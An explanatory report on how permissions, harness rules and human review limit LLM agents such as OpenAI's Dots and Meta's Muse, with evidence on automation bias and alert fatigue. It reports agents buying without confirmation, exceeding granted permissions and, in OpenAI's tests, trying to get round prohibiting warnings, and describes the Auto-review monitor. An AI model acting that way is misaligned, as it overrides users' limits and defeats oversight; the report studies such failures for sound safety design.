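A fall detector can only call somebody, whereas an assistant built on a large language model can lower the heating, answer the plumber's email and order groceries. The user states a goal in ordinary language and the assistant works out the steps. This suits odd jobs that nobody would write a dedicated program for, but it also makes operating limits harder to set, because nobody can list in advance everything the assistant might do.

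### From a request to an action

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a *harness*, an ordinary program that connects it to *tools* such as a calendar, a shop's website, a door lock or a patient record system.

The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness passes the model the user's request and a description of each tool. The model replies with a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives its arguments, for example "set temperature, hall, 20°C". The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model produces another call or a final answer. To move a dental appointment to next week, an agent has to look up the appointment, fetch the dentist's free times, compare them with the calendar and book one. The last call depends on the results of the earlier ones, so the agent works out its plan as it goes.

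The arguments an agent passes to a tool matter as much as its choice of tool. Lassiter and Bent describe a benchmark that counts a response as correct only if every tool and argument matches the expected answer, or if the task needed no tool and the model called none. An agent that picks the right tool but cancels Tuesday's appointment instead of Thursday's would therefore fail.

A thermostat that can choose any half-degree step from 16 to 22°C has 13 possible outputs, and an engineer can check them all. An agent that has 20 tools and makes ten calls in a row has 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about ten trillion, without counting the different arguments each call could take. The agent also lacks the feedback that lets an insulin pump correct itself, because an email to the wrong person usually produces no sign of the mistake.

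Mistakes tend to survive until the end of a task, so longer tasks are more likely to fail. If each step is 99% likely to be right, a four-step task succeeds 96% of the time and a twenty-step task 82%. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues limited the specialised agents in one of ExxonMobil's systems to chains of three or four steps.

### Two places to put a rule

How much an agent can decide on its own depends on which tools it has, what each permission covers (reading a calendar or also changing it), any caps on spending or time, and which actions need a person's confirmation. Developers and users can enforce these limits.

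An assistant's actions can be limited in two ways. One is a rule in the harness, the software that carries out the model's actions, which can refuse to make a payment until the user supplies a fingerprint. Like an interlock, this rule works whatever the model outputs. The other is a written instruction, such as "never send an email without asking me". An instruction can cover situations that no programmer foresaw but, like the written weight limits in DeepMind's robot tests, it works only if the model follows it. Harness rules are especially important because outsiders can plant instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads.

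OpenAI also uses a method between the two, in which a separate model, Auto-review, checks certain commands before they run and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing it for Dots, the personal agents OpenAI released in September 2026. The testers edited records of employees' dots so that an action was no longer permitted, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. They made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including spending money and destroying data. Auto-review was somewhat weaker where it was unclear whether the user had given permission, which matters in homes because people there rarely spell out exactly what they permit.

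### What Dots may do without asking

Each dot, an OpenAI assistant, has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and works even when nobody has messaged it. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which announced the opening of Dots to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has just bought. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy unprompted and starts a refund request once the user approves.

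This background work is read-only by default. According to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, its tools cannot send messages, change content in apps or control the user's browser. For everything else, a dot starts with OpenAI's built-in rules on when to ask the user, and users can add their own. Users also choose how freely ChatGPT may use connected apps. The table lists the four settings from OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

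| Setting | Reading information | Low-risk changes | Higher-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Allow read actions | Goes ahead | Asks | Asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | Usually goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks or refuses |
| Allow all actions | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead, unless another safeguard stops it |

OpenAI says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. Its examples include sending a message, editing a file, changing who can see something and making a purchase. The standard account-wide menu does not include "Allow all actions", which may be available only for individual apps or accounts.

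The settings don't cover every distinction a user might want. Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, says Dots does not accept read-only access to cloud storage. Someone who wants a dot to look up a clause in their lease must therefore give it access that also lets it alter files, and rely on the permission setting to stop it from doing so. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, accepted that the controls need to be far more detailed.

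Embiricos also said that users had criticised the cautious initial settings because their dots kept asking for permission. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in December that a dot was now "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. Fewer questions make the product more pleasant to use, but OpenAI also changed when a dot asks before acting, including for users who had not touched their settings.

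Purchases are checked more strictly. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released to some American subscribers in November, the dot finds the product and fills the basket, and the user approves each payment with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). But Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has already saved on a shop's website. The scan is part of the Wallet, so with saved cards the user relies on the dot to ask first. OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*. The dot would make those purchases within operating limits, without approval of each one.

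Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes a new activity view, where users can see what a dot, as the agents are called, is doing and stop a task. Stopping a task or choosing a stricter permission setting does not end the dot's access to apps. To do that, the user has to disconnect the account. Users cannot yet delete single memories, so they must delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained about them.

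### Meta's Muse and smart speakers

Muse, Meta's personal agent, has more than 10 million users. Like a dot, it can shop up to the point of payment, which the user confirms with a security check. A user can also cut off an agent like Muse by revoking its access in the settings of the email or calendar account it uses.

Sellers also impose limits on agents. Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security, though Amazon also has a rival assistant to promote. Delta and United Airlines bar agents from making purchases, so an agent may be unable to buy a ticket even with its user's full permission. DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from agents, so there is little experience yet of how well the payment checks work in everyday use.

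Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home bring language models to the smart speakers that many people already use to control lights and heating. These speakers carry out ordinary commands without asking for confirmation, which would add little because the person who gave the command is usually in the room and can see the result. Door locks are the usual exception. Amazon has long kept unlocking by voice switched off until the owner enables it and sets a spoken code, since a speaker can pick up a voice through an open window. The speaker's off switch is a button that disconnects the microphone. It prevents new requests but doesn't cancel routines that are already scheduled.

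Owners have more control if they assemble the system themselves. In Home Assistant, a free smart-home program, the owner chooses which devices to expose to a language model, and the model cannot operate a lock the owner has left off the list, however anyone words the request. In Home Assistant's *OpenAI Conversation*, owners can also choose whether the model may search the web and whether those searches include the home's location.

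### Hospital offices and industrial sites

In a hospital, the people who use an agent rarely set its limits. OpenAI offers hospitals a connection to Epic, the medical records system, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT* describes as a way to "review authorized patient information". Under OpenAI's scheme for organisations, administrators decide who may use a connected app, and a separate permission controls when ChatGPT asks for approval. When an approval request appears, staff cannot choose "Always allow", as a private user sometimes can. Administrators can also disable an app for everyone, but this may break other functions that depend on it.

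Read-only access is a weaker safeguard in hospitals than at home. Liu, Saxena and Asthana score agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). An agent that can only read or advise gets the lowest score for what it can do, but it still gets the highest score for data sensitivity if it handles regulated data. Such an agent can harm a patient by leaking a diagnosis, even if it never changes the record.

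Nobody can approve each sentence of a live conversation, so the limits on agents that phone patients have to be set beforehand. OpenAI sells organisations a product called Presence, which it says lets staff define an agent's policies, guardrails and approved actions, and run simulations. A hospital using something similar might let the agent confirm or move appointments without asking, but require it to pass the call to a nurse if the patient describes a symptom. The hospital should also be cautious about preparation instructions, because a patient who eats breakfast on bad advice may lose their place on the operating list, whereas a clerk can correct a wrong appointment time. Renewing a prescription, which AI now does in a pilot in Utah, is a medical decision rather than an administrative one like moving a scan.

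Industrial companies also have to choose whether an agent may act or only advise. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that helps ExxonMobil's engineers deal with about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It searches databases, interprets drawings and calculates equipment sizes. It can carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company restricts it to advice because its answers often can't be checked against an independent record, and installing the wrong equipment down a well is hard to undo.

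A second ExxonMobil agent, which finds and fills gaps in drilling data, has more freedom because it can run the repair job itself once a supervisor approves. A bad repair could corrupt other data, but engineers can check the result against the original source and reverse it. The harness limits how many times the agent may repeat a step and passes along the identity of the person who made the request. Supervisors can step in and stop the agent at any point.

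The same reasoning would apply to a maintenance agent in a factory. By default, it could rank machines by wear and draft work orders, and a planner would confirm each order before anyone acted on it. The people who run a production line should keep the decision to stop it for repairs, because lost output cannot be recovered. To switch the agent off, the factory could revoke its access to the planning system and return to its ordinary maintenance schedule.

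### "Get the house ready, we are back on Friday"

A family on holiday sends this message to an assistant with access to their email, calendar, thermostat, robot vacuum and grocery shop. The table gives one reasonable set of permissions.

| Step | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the arrival time in the calendar and the airline's email | Allowed | It changes nothing |
| Warm the house before the family arrives | Allowed, between 16 and 22°C | Cheap and easy to undo |
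| Run the robot vacuum on Friday morning | Allowed | It can do little harm |
| Put milk, bread and fruit in an online basket | Allowed, up to €60 | Nobody has bought anything yet |
| Pay for the basket | Needs confirmation | A budget is a limit, not an instruction to buy |
| Tell the neighbour to stop feeding the cat | Needs confirmation; drafting is allowed | If the date is wrong, the cat goes hungry |
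| Book the cleaner for Thursday | Needs confirmation | It costs money and lets someone into the house |
| Delete the neighbour's door code | Needs confirmation | The family may need help if the flight is late |
| Unlock the door for the grocery courier | Forbidden | Nobody is there to see who comes in |
| Preheat the oven for dinner | Forbidden | It could start a fire in an empty house |
| Pay an electricity bill found in the inbox | Forbidden | Nobody asked for it, and someone may have paid already |

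These reasons resemble several of the dimensions Liu and colleagues use, such as whether an action is reversible, how many people it could harm and whether the agent can carry out transactions. Their scheme rates an agent as high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension. An agent with eleven scores of 1 and a single 3 would average only 1.17, so averaging alone would hide the one serious danger. The rule makes sense for deciding how closely to examine an agent, but it gives little guidance on what to permit. It rates both a household assistant that can pay for groceries and any agent with long-term memory as high-risk, so the family has to judge each step separately.

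The request is also vague. In *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI advises users to avoid prompts like "Check my email and handle everything", and "get the house ready" is nearly as vague. "Friday" could mean lunchtime or a flight that lands just before midnight. If the calendar and the airline's email disagree, the assistant should ask. If it guesses wrongly, the steps it may take alone will at worst heat an empty house, clean the floor and fill a basket that the family abandons.

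ChatGPT's settings would reproduce only part of this table. "Allow low-risk actions" would let the assistant fill the basket, but the assistant would either ask before paying or refuse to pay. No setting corresponds to the €60 cap, so the family would have to write it as an instruction. They could set the temperature limits in the thermostat's own app, where the limits hold even if the assistant misunderstands, and keep the lock safe by never connecting it. The assistant could put all four confirmations in one message on Wednesday evening, which would be less annoying than four messages and more likely to be read.

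### How often agents get it wrong

Early agents made mistakes that were easy to spot. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* asked Operator, OpenAI's first web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to confirm purchases. In *ChatGPT Agent*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) describes giving Operator a grocery list. It misread "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15" and put 13 of the 16 items in the basket. A month later its successor added 15 of the items but gave up at the login page, apparently because a safety check didn't recognise that the shop's parent company ran the login. The egg purchase resulted from too little checking, and the failed login apparently from too much.

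Newer agents do better, but unevenly. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes a July benchmark of 676 tasks on Apple computers. The best combination of model and harness solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times. The 27% of tasks it solved only sometimes are more troublesome for a household than the 15% it never solved, because an errand that went well last week may fail this week. One model solved 73.7% of tasks on the first attempt in a harness with a command line and ready-made recipes for common chores, but only 39.2% when it had just a screen, mouse and keyboard. The richer harness had no advantage on tasks without a recipe.

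An agent can complete a task correctly and still break its rules. ShellBench, a test published in November 2026, gave agents personal errands amid emails, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, 15.7% of all attempts broke at least one safety requirement, as did about 10% of the attempts that got the right result. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time, which is why the family's table forbids paying bills. In another, they overlooked a child who needed picking up from school 79.5% of the time. Neither Dots nor Muse was tested in its own software, where extra safeguards might have caught some of these errors.

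OpenAI tested Dots in its own harness, on office tasks that it chose because they were likely to cause trouble, and reports severe misbehaviour in 0.84% of cases. Testers also changed the permissions or the scope of the job partway through 49 tasks. The dot adapted correctly in 45 of them, including all 17 in which testers explicitly changed a permission. In the other four, the boundaries were somewhat unclear.

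The same tests support putting important limits in the harness. When a warning prohibited an action, the model behind Dots kept trying to get round the warning in 15% to 17% of runs. When Auto-review guarded the prohibited action, the model never completed it. The gap is large, but it doesn't measure the benefit exactly because the tests used different tasks.

Agents seem more likely to exceed their permissions as they take on more tasks for a user. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the scope of permission often changed without the user announcing it. The dot exceeded its permission in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe. Typically, the dot carried information from one task into another or edited a shared document. Similarly, a dot allowed to search a family's inbox for a flight time could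 include something it read there in a message to the cleaner weeks later. Letting the dot reason more reduced violations in the longer series. Users can also lower the risk by disconnecting an account once the task that needed it is done.

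## Approval by a person before the decision takes effect

Prior approval is the most common safeguard for automated decisions, whether the decision is a mealtime dose of insulin, a valve setting or a grocery payment. A reviewer can stop bad decisions but can also turn down good ones. If the machine is usually right, the reviewer may reject more good decisions than bad ones.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

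Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the correct decisions. The final errors are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer added:

final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Requiring a person's approval can increase the number of errors. Suppose a system is wrong 3% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the system makes 300 errors. The reviewer corrects 150 of them but wrongly overrides 194 of the 9,700 correct decisions, leaving 344 errors, or 3.4%.

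Review reduces errors only if the final rate is lower than e, which means that

f < c × e ÷ (1 − e)

In the example, the limit is 0.5 × 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.5%. The limit falls quickly as the system improves, so a reviewer who improves the results of a poor system can worsen those of a good one.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Corrected by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Final errors | Highest f at which review helps |
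|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 1,160 | 12.5% |
| 3% | 300 | 150 | 194 | 344 | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 199 | 224 | 0.25% |

The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If the machine's errors do ten times as much harm as a needless refusal, the limit on f in the example rises from 1.5% to 15%. At home, the machine's errors often do more harm, because someone who refuses a correct payment can make it later, but someone who approves a fraudulent one may never get the money back. If an agent gets bill payments wrong as often as the agents in ShellBench did, almost any reviewer is an improvement.

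Review also takes time. If the reviewer in the example wrongly overrode only 0.5% of correct decisions, review would prevent one error in every 99 cases. At 30 seconds a case, that is 49 minutes of work for each error prevented. If a manager then cut the time to 15 seconds a case and the reviewer caught a quarter of the errors instead of half, review would prevent one error in every 377 cases. Each error prevented would then take 94 minutes of work, nearly twice as long.

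People also find rare errors harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers who searched cluttered images for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer's c is therefore likely to fall as the system improves, just as the limit on f tightens. People may also put in less effort when the system is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a better AI read CVs less carefully and did worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

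### Accepting wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation, and some of the most striking figures come from radiology.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The product was a simulation, so the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they have learned to trust, not how often a real tool misleads them.

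A later study tested what happens when software misses a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the AI had missed something in 14 of the study's 60 mammograms and raised a false alarm in 14. Where the AI had missed a cancer, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader's sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Readers' eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time. Anyone who approves a "normal" result is in a similar position, since nothing on the screen shows them where to look.

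Advice from language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians do worse with flawed advice than with no advice.

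The bias is weaker in some settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. In an experiment with 28 pathology experts, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that inaccurate advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of about 7%.

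Reviewers can also miss errors without any bias, because cases that are hard for the software may be hard for them too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, or 2.3%. The pathologists got 26 of those 120 right, so c was about 22%. In 93 they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, but in 81 of these they had also been wrong without it. In the other 12 they had abandoned a correct diagnosis.

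### Rejecting right advice

The lung trial also gives an estimate of f. With the AI's help, the pathologists were right in 4,804 readings and wrong in 460, an error rate of 8.7%, nearly four times the AI's own. The AI had been right in 366 of those 460, which makes f about 7.1%. At the trial's values of e and c, review would have reduced errors only if f had been below 0.5%. The pathologists were making their own diagnoses, and a reviewer who only has to press "approve" would probably overturn fewer correct AI diagnoses. But f would have to fall by more than nine-tenths before review reduced errors.

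Experts seem to discount good advice as well as accept bad advice. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and did not account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own.

A person who rejects a system's wrong answer may still not find the right one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while a list of five possible diagnoses made no clear difference. When the model's first choice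 was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time if they saw the list and 30% of the time if they saw the steps.

The radiologists who saw the steps therefore rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses and at most 9% of the right ones. If they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the right one, they would have cut the model's 20% error rate to about 13%. But the model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so in many cases they must have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another. The c in the formula counts only errors that the reviewer corrects, so a log of rejections will overstate it.

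### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision, as a reviewer does.

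Combinations of people and AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. In one experiment they cite, the AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were poor at detecting the fake reviews, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. They were better than the AI at classifying birds, and the combination did better than either.

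Nearly all those experiments predate the current generation of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the data. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but a large error is unlikely because the results closely match those of the earlier, manual analysis.

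In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources of a program called CORA. The physicians corrected 110 of their errors and abandoned 23 right answers. CORA's own accuracy works out at about 88% on the 192 questions that three physicians rated. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model, and the model also diagnosed the cases alone.

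| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions | 71% | About 88% | 83% |
| Diagnostic reasoning in written cases | 74% | About 90% | 76% |

Software designed for collaboration has narrowed the gap between clinicians using AI and AI alone, but has not closed it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that compared its own diagnosis with the clinician's and criticised both. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than with conventional resources when the AI gave its opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when it gave a second opinion. But according to *AI Consilium* (2026), the clinicians and the AI together did not reliably beat the AI alone.

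These experiments use cases with known answers, and the person usually has only the same text or image as the machine. This favours the machine, because a doctor on a ward can ask the patient another question, and a plant operator can go and look at the valve.

### Warnings that people click away

Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs, so hospitals have years of records of how people respond to prompts on a screen. Here the person makes the decision and the machine checks it, which is the reverse of human approval. But the doctor, like a reviewer, chooses between stopping to think and pressing a button.

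Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of warnings about drug interactions, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). The override rate alone doesn't show whether clinicians are wrong, because many warnings are needless. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies, and only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

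*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined more than 16,000 warnings chart by chart. Clinicians overrode nearly 96% of them, and reviewers judged 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. Clinicians also overrode 87% of the high-priority warnings, and hardly any of those overrides were justified. Clinicians who have learned that most warnings don't matter seem to dismiss the serious ones too.

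Staff also routinely override alerts from infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) covers 13.7 million infusions from 2014 to 2020. The average hospital's pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions, and staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts that could be overridden. Alerts for hard limits, which nobody can override, came about once every 40 infusions but accounted for 68% of the cases in which staff reprogrammed the pump. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. The data don't show how many of the original settings would have caused harm.

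An assistant at home should therefore ask for permission rarely. If it asks 20 times a day and 19 of the requests are trivial, its owner will approve the twentieth by reflex. On this evidence, OpenAI's decision to make dots ask less often about things the user has already allowed is sensible, as long as the remaining questions are the important ones.

### Approval as a formality

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms and argued in 2022 that they had two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the checking that the policies expect of them. Second, the presence of a reviewer reassures the public and lets agencies adopt systems they could not otherwise defend, and the reviewer can be blamed when those systems fail. Green proposed that agencies show in advance that an algorithm suits its task and that their form of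 oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review.

The experiments support much of the first claim. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) goes too far, however, in saying that earlier work by Green and Chen proved people incapable of judging an algorithm's accuracy reliably. CORA's users kept their own answer in 65% of the cases where they were right and the program was wrong, and adopted the program's answer in 64% of the cases where the reverse was true. They could therefore tell good advice from bad, though far from perfectly. The bird experiment also shows that people can improve on a machine when they have better knowledge of the task.

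The usual reply to Green is that approval works when the reviewer has independent information, enough time, the authority to refuse and suitable training, and when the organisation plants test errors to check that the reviewer catches them. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues on ethical grounds for some similar requirements, including that clinicians keep their authority and that nobody forces automation on them. The reply accepts much of Green's criticism, because an approval step without these conditions is the formality that Green describes. Researchers have tested some of the conditions much better than others.

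### Which conditions have been tested

The evidence for *independent information* is promising but thin. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, ran a second trial with planted errors, with 72 physicians. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each of its recommendations, based on the average judgement of three models from other families. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Because they saw both aids together, the trial can't show which one helped.

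Information from the system under review is riskier to rely on. When CORA was wrong and the physicians using it had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited sources seemed to support the program, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The citations the program chooses make both its right and wrong answers more persuasive. Agreement between a person and a machine can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study of bowel polyps in which experienced endoscopists were right 75.2% of the time and software 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time.

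Everett's trial compared having reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's opinion, as is often suggested, with showing them the AI's opinion first. The difference was not significant, though it slightly favored showing the AI's opinion first.

Rosbach's pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, once alone and once with AI, and worked under time pressure on half of the images. Under time pressure, they relied more on the AI and their estimates were less accurate when they did, but they did not abandon correct estimates more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. A screen with a single button for "yes" and a form to fill in for "no" therefore encourages approval.

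A time limit can make this step meaningless, as a system at a Shanghai hospital shows. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied software that flagged 123,914 doubtful prescriptions there in 2024. If a doctor gave a reason for ignoring one type of warning and a pharmacist was online, the case went to the pharmacist. If the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the prescription went through. The time ran out in 295 of the 1,384 cases that pharmacists received, so those prescriptions presumably went through without a pharmacist's approval.

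The same hospital offers the best evidence on authority. Doctors could ignore a reminder, and they withdrew 1% of the prescriptions that triggered one. Warnings, which doctors could override only by giving a reason, stopped 54%, and mandatory blocks stopped 97%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authority, because the hospital presumably kept its blocks for the most serious problems. Pharmacists' objections were less binding than the blocks. When a doctor rejected a pharmacist's objection, 58 of 60 prescriptions went ahead. Reviewers also have to know what authority they hold. The operators at ENEOS who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI evidently did not know.

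In the first Pakistani trial, planted AI errors misled physicians even though all 44 had completed 20 hours of training about AI, including practice in judging its output critically. Since everyone had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Experience of the work itself seems to protect people better. It reduced the effect in Dratsch's study, and *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. A hospital that uses AI for routine cases may give its staff less of that experience.

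Several of these trials show that planting errors is a practical way to measure c, but none tested whether it keeps reviewers alert in everyday work. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 100 automated prescription renewals a day, and the hospital adds two with deliberate mistakes. After 50 working days the pharmacist has seen 100 planted errors, enough to estimate c to within about ten percentage points. The software must block any planted renewals the pharmacist approves, and a second pharmacist has to check a sample of the renewals the first one rejected to estimate f. The rate at which a reviewer agrees with the software does not measure c, because it is 100% for a reviewer who approves everything.

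An organisation can also change which decisions reach the reviewer. In the earlier example of a system that makes 300 errors in 10,000 decisions, suppose 200 of the errors fall in a doubtful tenth of cases that the software can recognise. If it sends only those 1,000 cases for review, the same reviewer corrects 100 errors and adds 16. The total falls to 216, against 300 with no review and 344 with review of everything, and the reviewer has nine-tenths fewer cases to check. Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis gives some support to this approach, since people and AI did better in experiments that divided the work between them, though the researchers call that finding exploratory. The benefit depends on how well the software recognises its doubtful cases, because nobody checks the errors it makes with confidence.

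## Watching a running system and taking over

Live supervision avoids the delay of waiting for approval, but it prevents harm only if the person watching, whether a pump's wearer, a nurse or a plant operator, can step in soon enough.

### The time a takeover needs

A takeover has five steps. The person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and act. The body, plant or machine then has to respond. Each step waits for the one before, so a takeover works only if

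notice + understand + decide + act + response < time to harm

Suppose a pump has given a sleeping wearer too much insulin, and their glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. An alarm sounds at 70 mg/dL, 16 minutes before glucose reaches the seriously low level of 54. In a chemical plant, the liquid level in a distillation column is drifting from its target by half a percentage point a minute. An alarm sounds when it is 10 points off, and an interlock shuts the column down at 25, so the operator has 30 minutes to act. A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second towards someone half a metre away will reach them in half a second. The table gives plausible times for each step.

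| | Insulin error at night | Drifting column | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 minutes, to wake up | 1 minute | About 1 second for the first four steps |
| Understand | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | |
| Decide | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | |
| Act | 1 minute, to eat sugar | 2 minutes | |
| Response | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.3 seconds, to brake |
| Total | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 1.3 seconds |
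| Time to harm | 16 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.5 seconds |

The operator has five minutes to spare, but the wearer is four minutes too late, so an earlier alarm would help the wearer. The lowest safe alarm level is the dangerous level plus the rate of fall times the takeover time, or 54 + 1 × 20 = 74 mg/dL. If glucose were falling twice as fast, the alarm would have to sound at 94, a normal reading, so it would wake the wearer on many nights when nothing was wrong.

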